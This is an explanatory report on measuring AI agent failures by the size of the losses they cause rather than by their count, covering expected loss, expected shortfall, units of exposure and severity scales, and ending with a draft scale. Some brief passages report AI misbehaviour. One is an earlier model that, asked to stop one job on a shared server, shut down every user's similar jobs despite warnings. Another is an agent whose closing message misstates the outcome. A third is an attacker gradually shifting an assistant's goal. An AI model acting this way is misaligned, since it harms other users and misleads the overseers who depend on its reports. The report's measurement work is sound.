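# Measuring AI agent failures by severity when a few losses dominate

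## Why counting failures is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that can change things outside the conversation. An agent can look up a customer's order, decide whether the customer qualifies for a refund and send the money, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about refunds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report on insuring such systems, lists placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as typical actions. Developers mostly judge agents by how often they succeed, but a success rate treats every failure alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that this counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting someone's files. Measuring failures by severity means recording how much harm each one does as well as how many there are.

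Tests of agents start from a task with a defined starting point and a standard of success. The trace is the record of the agent's tool calls, messages and results on that task (OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes it as an end-to-end log). An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

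### Failures, damage and near misses

A failure is a run in which the agent does not do what someone properly asked of it, whether or not harm follows. Damage is an unwanted change in the world that the agent causes and that someone must repair, pay for or live with. A near miss is an event that could have caused damage but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. Suppose a refund agent with a $100 limit tries to pay out $900. If the payment server rejects the request, the run is a failure and the attempt is a near miss. If the server does not check the limit and the payment goes through, the run is still a failure, but the same attempt causes $800 of damage.

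A run that looks successful can also cause damage. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, on a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, describes a researcher asking an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation job on a shared server. The model ended it by taking down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. A grader that checked only whether the one job had stopped would have passed that run. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) graded each run twice. The task's own evaluator decided whether the agent had succeeded, and a second program checked the databases, the call log and the agent's messages for seven kinds of failure, including repeated writes that take effect twice, such as a duplicate payment. Runs could pass the evaluator and still be flagged for failures, so a pass rate is not a reliable count of failures.

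Users miss failures too, and they probably miss serious ones more often. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants rated 23 categories of agent failure on how serious each was and how easily a user would notice it, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. The categories rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). The easily noticed categories also tended to be more prevalent. These ratings are opinions about severity, not measured losses, so they can't be used to estimate how much money is lost to unnoticed failures. They do give a reason to expect that user complaints over-represent mild failures.

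### Frequency times severity

Frequency is the number of damaging failures per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts losses, such as tasks, tool calls, hours or spending. Severity is the size of the loss, given that a damaging failure has happened. Multiplying the frequency by the average severity gives the expected loss, which is the cost of damage spread over every task, harmless ones included:

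expected loss per task = damaging failures per task × mean severity

Suppose agent A fails on 5% of tasks and each failure costs $20. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $20, or $1 per task. Agent B fails on only 0.5% of tasks, but each failure costs $1,000, so its expected loss is 0.005 × $1,000, or $5 per task. Although B fails a tenth as often, its expected loss is five times as high. At its current failure rate, B would match A only if its average failure cost $200.

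Expected loss measures damage but leaves out the value of the work, so A's lower expected loss doesn't by itself make it the better purchase. Over the 10,000 tasks, B finishes 450 more than A and causes $40,000 more damage, so B is the better buy for anyone who values a finished task at more than about $89.

The example assumes that every failure does damage. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, drops that assumption by splitting frequency in two:

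expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × mean severity of the harm

If B's operator adds an approval step that stops nine in ten of its failures before they take effect, B still fails on 0.5% of tasks, so its failure count stays the same. But its damaging failures drop to 0.05% of tasks and its expected loss drops to $0.50, half of A's, provided the failures that get through are no worse than the ones the step catches. Srivastava treats harm from intended behaviour and harm from deliberate misuse separately. Neither requires a failure, so the formula does not cover them.

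*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) derives the split by assuming that harm requires a failure and that the failure rate does not depend on how much autonomy the system has. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. The case shows how severity can matter far more than frequency, but the paper's calculation is wrong. It sets the $440 million equal to an unknown failure probability, times a 0.9 chance of harm, times a maximum exposure of $500 million, and concludes that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. That product is an expected loss, averaged over many deployments, while the $440 million is the loss from one event. A firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same error would have lost the same amount when the error occurred, so a single loss,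 however large, is very little evidence of how often failures happen.

There is some evidence that AI failures are becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. Trout and colleagues built an index of incidents involving leading AI models and an index of those models' use. From 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over a similar period the largest losses seem to have grown. The notable case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a lawsuit against Google over false AI search results that cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A fivefold rise in mean severity would cancel the 80% fall in incidents per unit of use.

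It is unclear whether that has happened. Lawsuits like these come from the very top of the range, so we can infer little about the mean from them. The incident index combines misuse and chatbot output with the actions of agents, and Trout and colleagues themselves say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model apparently its best-aligned so far, meaning the closest to behaving as its developer intends, but also more capable and used more autonomously than any before it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's analogy that a seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does. This is because people follow a good guide up harder mountains. The analogy describes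 agent B's pattern quite well and makes it easy to believe, but it is a developer's judgement about its own product, with no loss figures behind it.

### Four ways to sum up a list of losses

The mean is only one way to reduce a list of losses to a single number, and which agent looks safer can depend on the method. Two more invented agents, for example, each have ten damaging failures in 1,000 tasks.

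| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Losses ($) | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 300, 400 | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, 30, 900 |
| Median | 60 | 10 |
| Mean | 111 | 100 |
| High quantile (smallest loss in the worst fifth) | 300 | 30 |
| Expected shortfall (average loss in the worst fifth) | 350 | 465 |

The median is the middle loss and describes a typical failure. The mean is the total loss divided by ten. A high quantile marks where the worst cases begin, and expected shortfall is the average loss within those worst cases. Expected shortfall is also called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR (Tasche, 2002, *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*).

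D looks safer than C on the median, the mean and the quantile, but more dangerous on expected shortfall. If D's largest loss rises from $900 to $2,000 and its other nine stay the same, its mean rises to $210 and its expected shortfall to $1,015, making D worse than C on both. The median and the quantile don't change, so D still looks ten times safer on the quantile. Of the four measures, only the mean gives the total loss when multiplied by the number of damaging failures.

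Banks encountered the weakness of quantiles long ago in a measure called value-at-risk. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) compares two portfolios of 1,000 euros. In the worst 5% of cases, one loses exactly 100 euros, while the other loses at least 100 euros, with no upper limit. Both have a 5% value-at-risk of 100 euros. That figure is the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, though practitioners often describe it as the maximum.

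Percentiles are even more misleading when they cover every task, because most tasks lose nothing. The 99th percentile of loss per task is $20 for agent A but zero for agent B, which loses money on only one task in 200. By this measure, the costlier agent appears to carry no risk. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of tasks, ranks the agents correctly. It is $20 for A and $500 for B, because half of B's worst 1% of tasks lose $1,000 each and the other half lose nothing.

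There is a trap here for anyone who computes expected shortfall from a formula. A common shorthand, which Srivastava also uses, takes the average of all losses at or above the quantile. B's quantile is zero, every task loses at least zero, and the shorthand therefore returns $5, which is just B's ordinary mean. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) warns that a definition of this sort behaves properly only for continuous distributions, and a list made up mostly of zeros is nothing like continuous. Acerbi and colleagues give a version that works in general. Written for losses, with *q* as the share of worst cases, *v* as the quantile and *L* as the loss, it is:

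expected shortfall = (1/*q*) × [ E(*L*; *L* > *v*) + (*q* − P(*L* > *v*)) × *v* ]

The first term in the bracket is what losses above the quantile contribute to the overall mean. The second adds enough losses exactly at the quantile to bring the worst cases up to the full share *q*. For B, this gives (0.005 × $1,000 + 0.005 × $0) / 0.01, or $500.

In D's original list, a single failure accounts for 90% of the total. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are rare but still dominate the total. The average of a sample can then be well below the true average until the sample includes one of these losses. Trout and colleagues think that losses from AI agents could have a heavy tail if nobody works to control the extremes, but this forecast has not yet been confirmed.

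### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) is the standard reference for this way of thinking about risk. Written when the safety of nuclear reactors was in dispute, it proposes that a risk analysis answer three questions, namely what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst one downwards gives a risk curve, which shows the chance of at least that much damage for every size of damage.

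Kaplan and Garrick objected to the phrase "probability times consequence" because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance and reduces the whole risk curve to its mean. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless credit them with the product. Their objection applies to AI agents. An agent that loses $1 million on one task in a million has an expected loss of $1 per task, the same as agent A. A large bank might not mind the difference, but a firm with $200,000 in its account could not absorb the $1 million loss. The curves for agents A and B also cross. A is more likely than B to lose at least $10 on a task (5% versus 0.5%), but only B can lose at least $100, and its chance of doing so is still 0.5%.

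So expected loss is the right measure for estimating the average cost of damage per task over a long run of use, but an owner can't use it to judge whether the business would survive that run. For that, Srivastava asks for a separate stress scenario, which describes a severe but plausible event and states its assumptions without assigning a probability. Srivastava would report a tail measure such as expected shortfall only where someone can defend the loss distribution behind it.

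Critics of reactor studies had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category called "other", with its own probability. One piece of evidence about that probability is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. The category is presumably large for an agent with broad access to other people's systems, and a test suite contains only the accidents its designers thought of.

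In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) wrote that likelihood is a frequency when a situation repeats, and that damage can have several components, such as money, injuries and reputation. Agents repeat tasks millions of times, so frequency per task is a natural measure of likelihood. Damage is harder to measure because not all of its components have a price.

### What would show that damage per task is falling?

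Trout and colleagues say their ultimate goal is an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile, the figure that made progress in road safety visible. It is a good model, but a falling count per mile shows that roads are getting less deadly because every death counts as one. Losses from agents range from a few dollars to many millions, so incidents per task can fall every year while damage per task rises.

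To show a real fall, someone would need the number of tasks in two periods, with "task" meaning much the same amount of work in both. They would also need the number of damaging failures in each period, including those in runs that passed and those no user noticed, and the size of each loss, measured on the same scale in both periods. Finally, they would need enough of the rare, large losses to make the two averages reliable. This is the hardest requirement to meet for an agent like B, which causes an average of one loss per 200 tasks.

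## Choosing whose losses count and the unit of use

Before scoring failures, anyone measuring loss per task has to decide whose losses count, for how long, and what counts as a unit of use. The first two choices determine the numerator, and the third determines the denominator. Different choices can make the same agent look safer or more dangerous, and the results diverge further as agents take on longer tasks.

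### Drawing the boundary of a loss

When the refund agent described earlier overpays a customer by $800, the operator loses $800 and the customer gains it. Society loses little beyond the staff time it takes to get the money back. If the agent wrongly refuses a valid $900 refund, the customer is $900 poorer and the operator's accounts show no loss. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore prefer an agent that wrongly refuses refunds to one that overpays them.

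Trout and colleagues draw a similar distinction for insurance, separating first-party losses, which fall on the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation, from liability for harm to a business partner, a customer or a member of the public. Liability includes a victim's loss only if the victim makes a claim. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for knock-on losses, which leaves users with uncompensated damage. Their measure, "claimable loss", subtracts the policy's deductible and is capped at the policy's limit. Under a $5,000 deductible, the insurer's figures would exclude all of agent B's $1,000 failures.

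The best way to tell whether damage is falling is probably to record everyone's losses, note who bore each one, and mark transfers such as the overpaid refund. An operator or insurer can pick out its own share from that record, but nobody can work out the customers' losses from the operator's accounts.

The result also depends on how long after a run losses are counted. A deleted backup does no harm until someone needs it, and a lawsuit can take years. If analysts count every loss known today, the newest model will look safer because its losses have had less time to surface. Counting only losses that surface within a fixed window after each run, say 180 days, removes that bias but leaves out slower losses, some of which are very large.

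It is safer to record near misses in a separate column from losses. For example, agent B's approval step blocks nine in ten damaging attempts. Counting only actual damage gives a frequency of 0.05% and a mean severity of $1,000, while including the blocked attempts as losses of zero gives 0.5% and $100. The expected loss is the same either way, but if one generation's log includes near misses and the next one's doesn't, mean severity appears to rise tenfold when nothing has changed. A separate column for near misses also helps show what the safeguard is worth. The safeguard's cost belongs in its own column too, because an agent with a full-time human reviewer may do almost no damage and still not be worth the expense.

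Some harm has no market price. Trout and colleagues mention wrongful-death suits among the recent cases involving AI. If analysts price a death, one case can outweigh years of refund errors, and the total then depends mostly on the price they chose. If they leave it out, the death adds nothing to the total. Reporting the number of deaths, injuries and privacy breaches beside the money total avoids both problems. Analysts who need a single number can also report a total that prices these harms, provided they use the same prices for every year they compare.

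### Would a person have done better?

People make costly mistakes too. Suppose a clerk doing agent A's tasks would cause $0.70 of damage per task, compared with A's $1. A's gross loss is then $1 per task, and its net loss, after subtracting the clerk's, is $0.30. The net loss is the right figure for deciding whether to replace the clerk, but the gross loss is right for an insurer or a victim, because they lose the same amount whether or not a clerk might have made the same mistake.

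The clerk's figure is hard to find because the many tests that compare agents with people mostly record speed or quality. The best-known human baseline comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks it sets for agents. METR generally uses the average time of the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises the agents' scores by 28–47%, because the tasks turn out to be harder for people than the successful times suggest. The failed attempts matter most for a baseline of losses.

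The quality of an agent's work is a poor measure of the damage the agent does. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But a memo can fall short of that standard because it is dull, without causing any loss.

Agents also do some work that nobody would have done without them. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, note that workers may shift towards activities that AI makes cheaper. Without the agent, these extra tasks would cause no loss, so their net loss equals their gross loss. If half of A's tasks are extra, its net loss averages $0.65 per task, more than twice the $0.30 that simple subtraction gives. Because so little is known about the human figure, it seems wise to report gross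 losses first and any baseline beside them.

### What to divide by

The task is the natural unit, but it needs a definition. METR treats a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. By that rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Without such a rule, an operator could halve its loss per task by splitting each job in two.

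Tool calls, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and hours of running time are easy to log, but they measure activity, and an inefficient agent produces more of it. Salman and colleagues ran two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 23 prompts. Each fully completed 26%, but OpenClaw took about three times as long on average. The study did not measure damage. If the two had caused equal damage per task, OpenClaw's loss per hour would have been about a third of NanoBot's, purely because it was slower.

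Spending is a stronger candidate for the unit of use. METR (2026) argues for money as the common measure when comparing agents with people, since it can combine tokens, labour and the computing power that experiments use. But spending also includes waste. In most of METR's own trial runs, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost, partly because its set-up was probably inefficient. The measure also changes with prices. If the price of tokens halves and the agent behaves exactly as before, its loss per dollar spent on tokens doubles.

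In principle, the value of the work done is the best denominator for society, because it compares harm with benefit. Hardly anyone can measure that value, but the time a person would have needed for the same work is a workable substitute. METR measures the length of a task this way.

### Longer tasks make the measures disagree

METR's headline figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The agent's own running time is typically several times shorter on tasks it completes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing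 tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Trout and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months, or an eightfold increase in a year.

In the invented example below, an operator's tasks also lengthen eightfold. The older agent causes an expected $1 of damage per task and the newer one $4.

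| Unit of use | Units per task, older agent | Units per task, newer agent | Loss per unit, older | Loss per unit, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 1 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Tool call | 20 | 200 | $0.05 | $0.02 |
| Hour of running time | 0.25 | 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Million tokens | 0.1 | 1 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Dollar of spending | 2 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Hour of human work replaced | 1 | 8 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

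Damage per task has quadrupled, while damage per hour of running time has stayed level and damage per hour of human work has halved. All six rows are correct, so a developer could make the trend look good by reporting damage per tool call, and a critic could make it look bad by reporting damage per task.

The tasks people give agents probably haven't lengthened as fast as the horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, while ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone measuring exposure therefore needs to know the length of the tasks people actually give agents.

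In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its researchers' agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' daily running time grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. If the company's losses from agents had grown fivefold over the same period, its loss per hour of running time would have fallen by more than half.

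Human hours are also an imprecise unit. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend in loss per human hour is therefore more trustworthy than its level.

### Safer at everything and worse on average

Changing to longer tasks can mislead even someone who sticks to one denominator. Suppose 90% of an operator's tasks are short, with an expected loss of $0.10 each, and 10% are long, with an expected loss of $5:

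0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $5 = $0.59 per task

A new model then halves both losses. Because it is so much better, the operator gives it more long jobs, until the mix is half and half:

0.5 × $0.05 + 0.5 × $2.50 ≈ $1.28 per task

Each kind of task is twice as safe, yet loss per task has more than doubled. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the pooled data. The old model would have lost $2.55 per task on the new mix of tasks, so the change in mix added $1.96 and the better model removed about $1.28.

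The higher average reflects a real increase in the operator's expected damage, from $5,900 to $12,750 over 10,000 tasks. But those tasks also accomplish much more work. If a short task replaces 15 minutes of human work and a long one replaces eight hours, the expected loss per human hour replaced has fallen from about $0.58 to $0.31.

Permissions confound comparisons in the same way. Suppose an older refund agent can pay out at most $100 and sends a wrong refund on 1% of tasks, at an average cost of $80, so its expected loss is $0.80 per task. Its successor makes the mistake half as often, which would cut the expected loss to $0.40 if the cap stayed the same and wrong refunds still averaged $80. But because the new agent makes fewer mistakes, the operator raises the cap to $1,000. The average wrong refund grows to $400, and the expected loss rises to $2 per task.

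Losses can also rise when supervisors come to trust an agent and step back, even if the model stays the same or improves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports OpenAI's finding that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. Any losses on such tasks come from the agent and supervisor working together. Salman and colleagues note more generally that the model, tools, permissions and resource budgets jointly determine each result, so a difference between two whole systems can't be attributed to the model alone.

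### Matching the remedy to the question

Holding the mix of tasks fixed shows whether a model has become safer at the same work, much as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age. On the original mix of nine short tasks to one long one, the new model's loss is about $0.30 per task and the old model's is $0.59, which correctly shows that the loss has halved.

The choice of mix can still determine whether the average loss rises or falls. If the loss on short tasks halves but the loss on long tasks rises from $5 to $5.20, the average falls from $0.59 to about $0.57 on the old mix and rises from $2.55 to about $2.63 on the new one. Both averages are worth publishing. METR (2026) faced this issue when it enlarged its test suite, and concluded that it was important to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. A fixed mix also becomes outdated because it leaves out jobs that only newer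 models can do. Those jobs have no earlier loss rate for comparison, so they need to be reported separately.

Reporting by stratum, meaning a separate figure for each kind of task, shows where the damage occurs and lets an operator weight the figures by its own mix of tasks. Task length alone won't define the strata well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents in OpenAI's research succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models). Bands of task length also need to be chosen carefully. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from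 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Even careful stratification doesn't remove selection effects. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's task mix changed during the months in question, so better choices about what to delegate might explain part of the improvement. People may have learned which four-hour jobs to do themselves. Ruling this out requires giving both models the same tasks.

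Holding permissions and review constant separates the model's effect on losses from the effect of the trust people place in it. Xu and colleagues would confine each agent to a defined role, which fixes the type of task and limits permissions so that the agent's records stay comparable. A tester can also run the new model twice, once with the old permissions and once with the new. In the refund example, losses are $0.40 per task in the first run and $2 in the second, so the wider permissions add $1.60. Testing only with the old permissions would miss any damage that the new ones make possible.

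None of these adjustments belongs in an estimate of the total losses agents cause society. That estimate needs the live mix of tasks, the permissions operators grant and the losses of everyone affected. This is also why the incident-to-usage index from Trout and colleagues can't show by itself whether models are becoming safer. The estimate also needs the number of tasks, because if loss per task halves while the number of tasks triples, total damage rises by half.

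## Building a severity scale

Damage is easy to add up when every loss has a monetary value, but many incident records only describe what happened. A severity scale sorts those descriptions into levels. Engineers in several fields already use such scales, mostly to decide what to fix first or whom to alert. People who borrow one for agents need to know which calculations are valid with its numbers.

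### Incident levels, hazard categories and failure scores

Software companies sort incidents into SEV (severity) or P (priority) levels, with 1 as the worst. *Severity Levels*, published by the alerting software company PagerDuty, defines five. SEV-1 is a critical problem that affects many customers or exposes their data, and it calls for a public announcement. SEV-3 includes a partial loss of function for a minority of customers, and SEV-5 is a cosmetic bug that gets a ticket. Staff who can't decide between two levels pick the more severe one and review it afterwards, to avoid arguing during the incident.

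That rule is sensible in an emergency, but it inflates the recorded severity unless someone does the review. According to GitLab's *Document criteria for potential exceptions to our definition of emergency*, support staff rarely downgraded emergencies, even though many did not meet the company's written definition.

*Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* adapts SEV levels to agents. SEV-1 is an unauthorised action that is irreversible or affects the outside world, SEV-2 is a wrong action with reversible effects, SEV-3 is a failed task that the agent abandons safely, and SEV-4 is inefficiency. Each level has an incident budget, and a team that uses up a budget stops releasing features and works on reliability. The levels don't account for the size of the loss. For example, an unauthorised $5 payment that nobody can recover is SEV-1, while an authorised $1 million payment to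 the wrong account is SEV-2 if the bank can return it.

The US military's system safety standard includes monetary loss and environmental damage among the criteria for its four severity categories. A hazard needs to meet only one of a category's criteria to be placed in it. The current version is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, listed as the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

| Category | Monetary loss | Injury |
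|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10 million or more | Death or permanent total disability |
| Critical | $1 million to $10 million | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital |
| Marginal | $100,000 to $1 million | At least one lost day of work |
| Negligible | Under $100,000 | No lost days of work |

A matrix then combines the category with a probability level to give a High, Serious, Medium or Low risk. The labels can vary between users of the standard. For example, an Air Force test complex still relied on 882E in its 2026 rules but merged Medium and Low into Low. The standard may get a successor, since a 2024 presentation to the NDIA, a defence industry association, described a working group that would advise on revising, cancelling or partly replacing it.

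The tenfold money bands are worth copying for agents, but the limits are far too high. Every failure by the invented agents in this report so far would be rated Negligible. At the top of the scale, Knight Capital's $440 million loss would fall in the same category as a $10 million loss.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a design part by part and ask how each part could fail. They traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection (10 means that checks are least likely to catch it), then multiply the three scores into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The detection score is useful for agents, given the evidence that users notice serious failures less easily. Multiplying the scores is a mistake, for reasons given below. In 2019, the trade bodies AIAG and VDA published a car industry handbook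 that replaced the product with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action.

### Scores for nuclear events and software flaws

The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes levels 1–3 as incidents and levels 4–7 as accidents. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and the state of the plant's layered safeguards. They can therefore rate an event that harmed nobody if the safeguards didn't work as intended.

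INES, the international scale for nuclear events, comes closest to what agents need, but the IAEA warns against using it to compare the safety performance of facilities, organisations or countries. A level shows how serious one event was. It doesn't account for exposure, such as the number of reactors a country runs, and a country with more reactors will have more events. The same warning applies to comparing two generations of agents, because one may have been used more than the other.

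The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the designers of the current version derived its scores. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how badly the flaw exposes data. The designers grouped the roughly 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets in pairs, and the designers used those comparisons to rank the sets with the Elo method, which ranks chess players from the results of their games. Five people set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. The designers then mapped the 270 sets to 101 scores.

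In the Elo step, a wide gap between two sets means that experts would nearly always agree on which is worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse. A flaw scoring 9 may do a thousand times as much damage as one scoring 4.5, or only three times as much.

The base score also leaves out how likely an attack is and what the affected system is used for, so FIRST says it measures severity and nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Many people do anyway. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that more than half of the roughly 25,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 had high or critical base scores. Missing information also raises scores. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's vulnerability database, says that a flaw published without any details gets a 10.

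OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has adapted CVSS for AI agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March 2026. An assessor starts with the CVSS score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. The formula is:

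AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of traits / 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat factor is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 if working exploit code exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor runs from 1 with weak safeguards to 0.67 with strong ones. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until its answers become inaccurate. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS, and the agent's traits add up to 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the final score to 7.1 and the rating from Low to High.

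The formula is useful for identifying the agent's permissions as the thing to fix in such a case, but it is a poor measure of damage. All ten of OWASP's worked examples score High or Critical. An agent that shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2, less than the 9.7 for an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. Strong safeguards lower a score by a third, whether they prevent half of the damage or 99% of it. Because CVSS assumes an attacker, an agent that deletes a database through its own bad judgement has no obvious starting score.

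### Why level numbers are not amounts

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales from ratio scales. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so relabelling levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 5 and 90 would lose no information. A ratio scale, such as money, has equal units and a true zero, so $200 is twice $100. Adding, averaging and multiplying therefore make sense for dollar amounts, but with ordinal labels the result depends on which labels someone chose.

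Suppose two more invented agents, E and F, each have ten damaging failures in the same number of tasks. E's are all at level 2, while F has nine at level 1 and one at level 4. If a loss is typically $300 at level 1, $3,000 at level 2 and $300,000 at level 4, E has lost $30,000 and F has lost $302,700, even though F's average level is lower (1.3, compared with 2.0 for E).

Multiplying scores can misrank failures in the same way. Suppose an FMEA team scores a duplicate payment 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives 90. A formatting error gets 3, 8 and 4, which gives 96, so the team fixes the formatting first. But if the duplicate payment costs $1 million and happens once in 10,000 tasks, its expected loss is $100 per task, compared with 40 cents for a formatting error that costs $20 and happens once in 50 tasks.

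OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal. The warning is correct, but it applies equally to the AIVSS formula, which adds up ten ordinal trait scores and multiplies the sum by the difference between an ordinal CVSS score and the maximum of 10.

Risk matrices avoid explicit arithmetic, but they can still rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. With its example probability bands, 882E's matrix rates a 0.2% chance of losing $10 million as High, although the expected loss is $20,000. It rates a 0.09% chance of losing $440 million as only Serious, although the expected loss is $396,000.

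Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is the pattern of agents A and B.

Defenders of matrices, including the risk consultant Julian Talbot in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?*, reply that their purpose is triage. A team with forty open incidents has to start somewhere, and a rough order that everyone understands may be better than a precise estimate that arrives next month. This seems right for triage, which only requires a roughly correct order. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, takes a similar approach by using the CVSS severity bands in its decision tables without the numerical scores. But a matrix can't show whether damage per task is falling, because that requires measuring amounts of damage.

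### A draft scale for agent failures

The scale below takes its tenfold bands from 882E and INES, with limits low enough for everyday agent work. It is an untested draft. As in INES, a higher number is worse. Each band includes its lower limit.

| Level | Money | Data | Service | People | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | A few wrong entries that a user can correct | One user delayed | Inconvenience | None |
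| 2 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Important data lost, then restored from an ordinary backup | One customer or team unable to work for up to a day | Injury needing first aid | Compensate a customer |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000 | Important data restored only by hand or with outside help | Many customers without a main function for up to a day | Injury needing a doctor | Report to a regulator |
| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million | Important data lost for good, or sensitive personal data exposed | Many customers without a main function for more than a day | Injury needing a hospital stay | Warn the people affected |
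| 5 | $1 million or more | Permanent loss of data on which lives or an organisation's survival depend | An essential public service stops | Death or permanent disability | Withdraw the agent from use |

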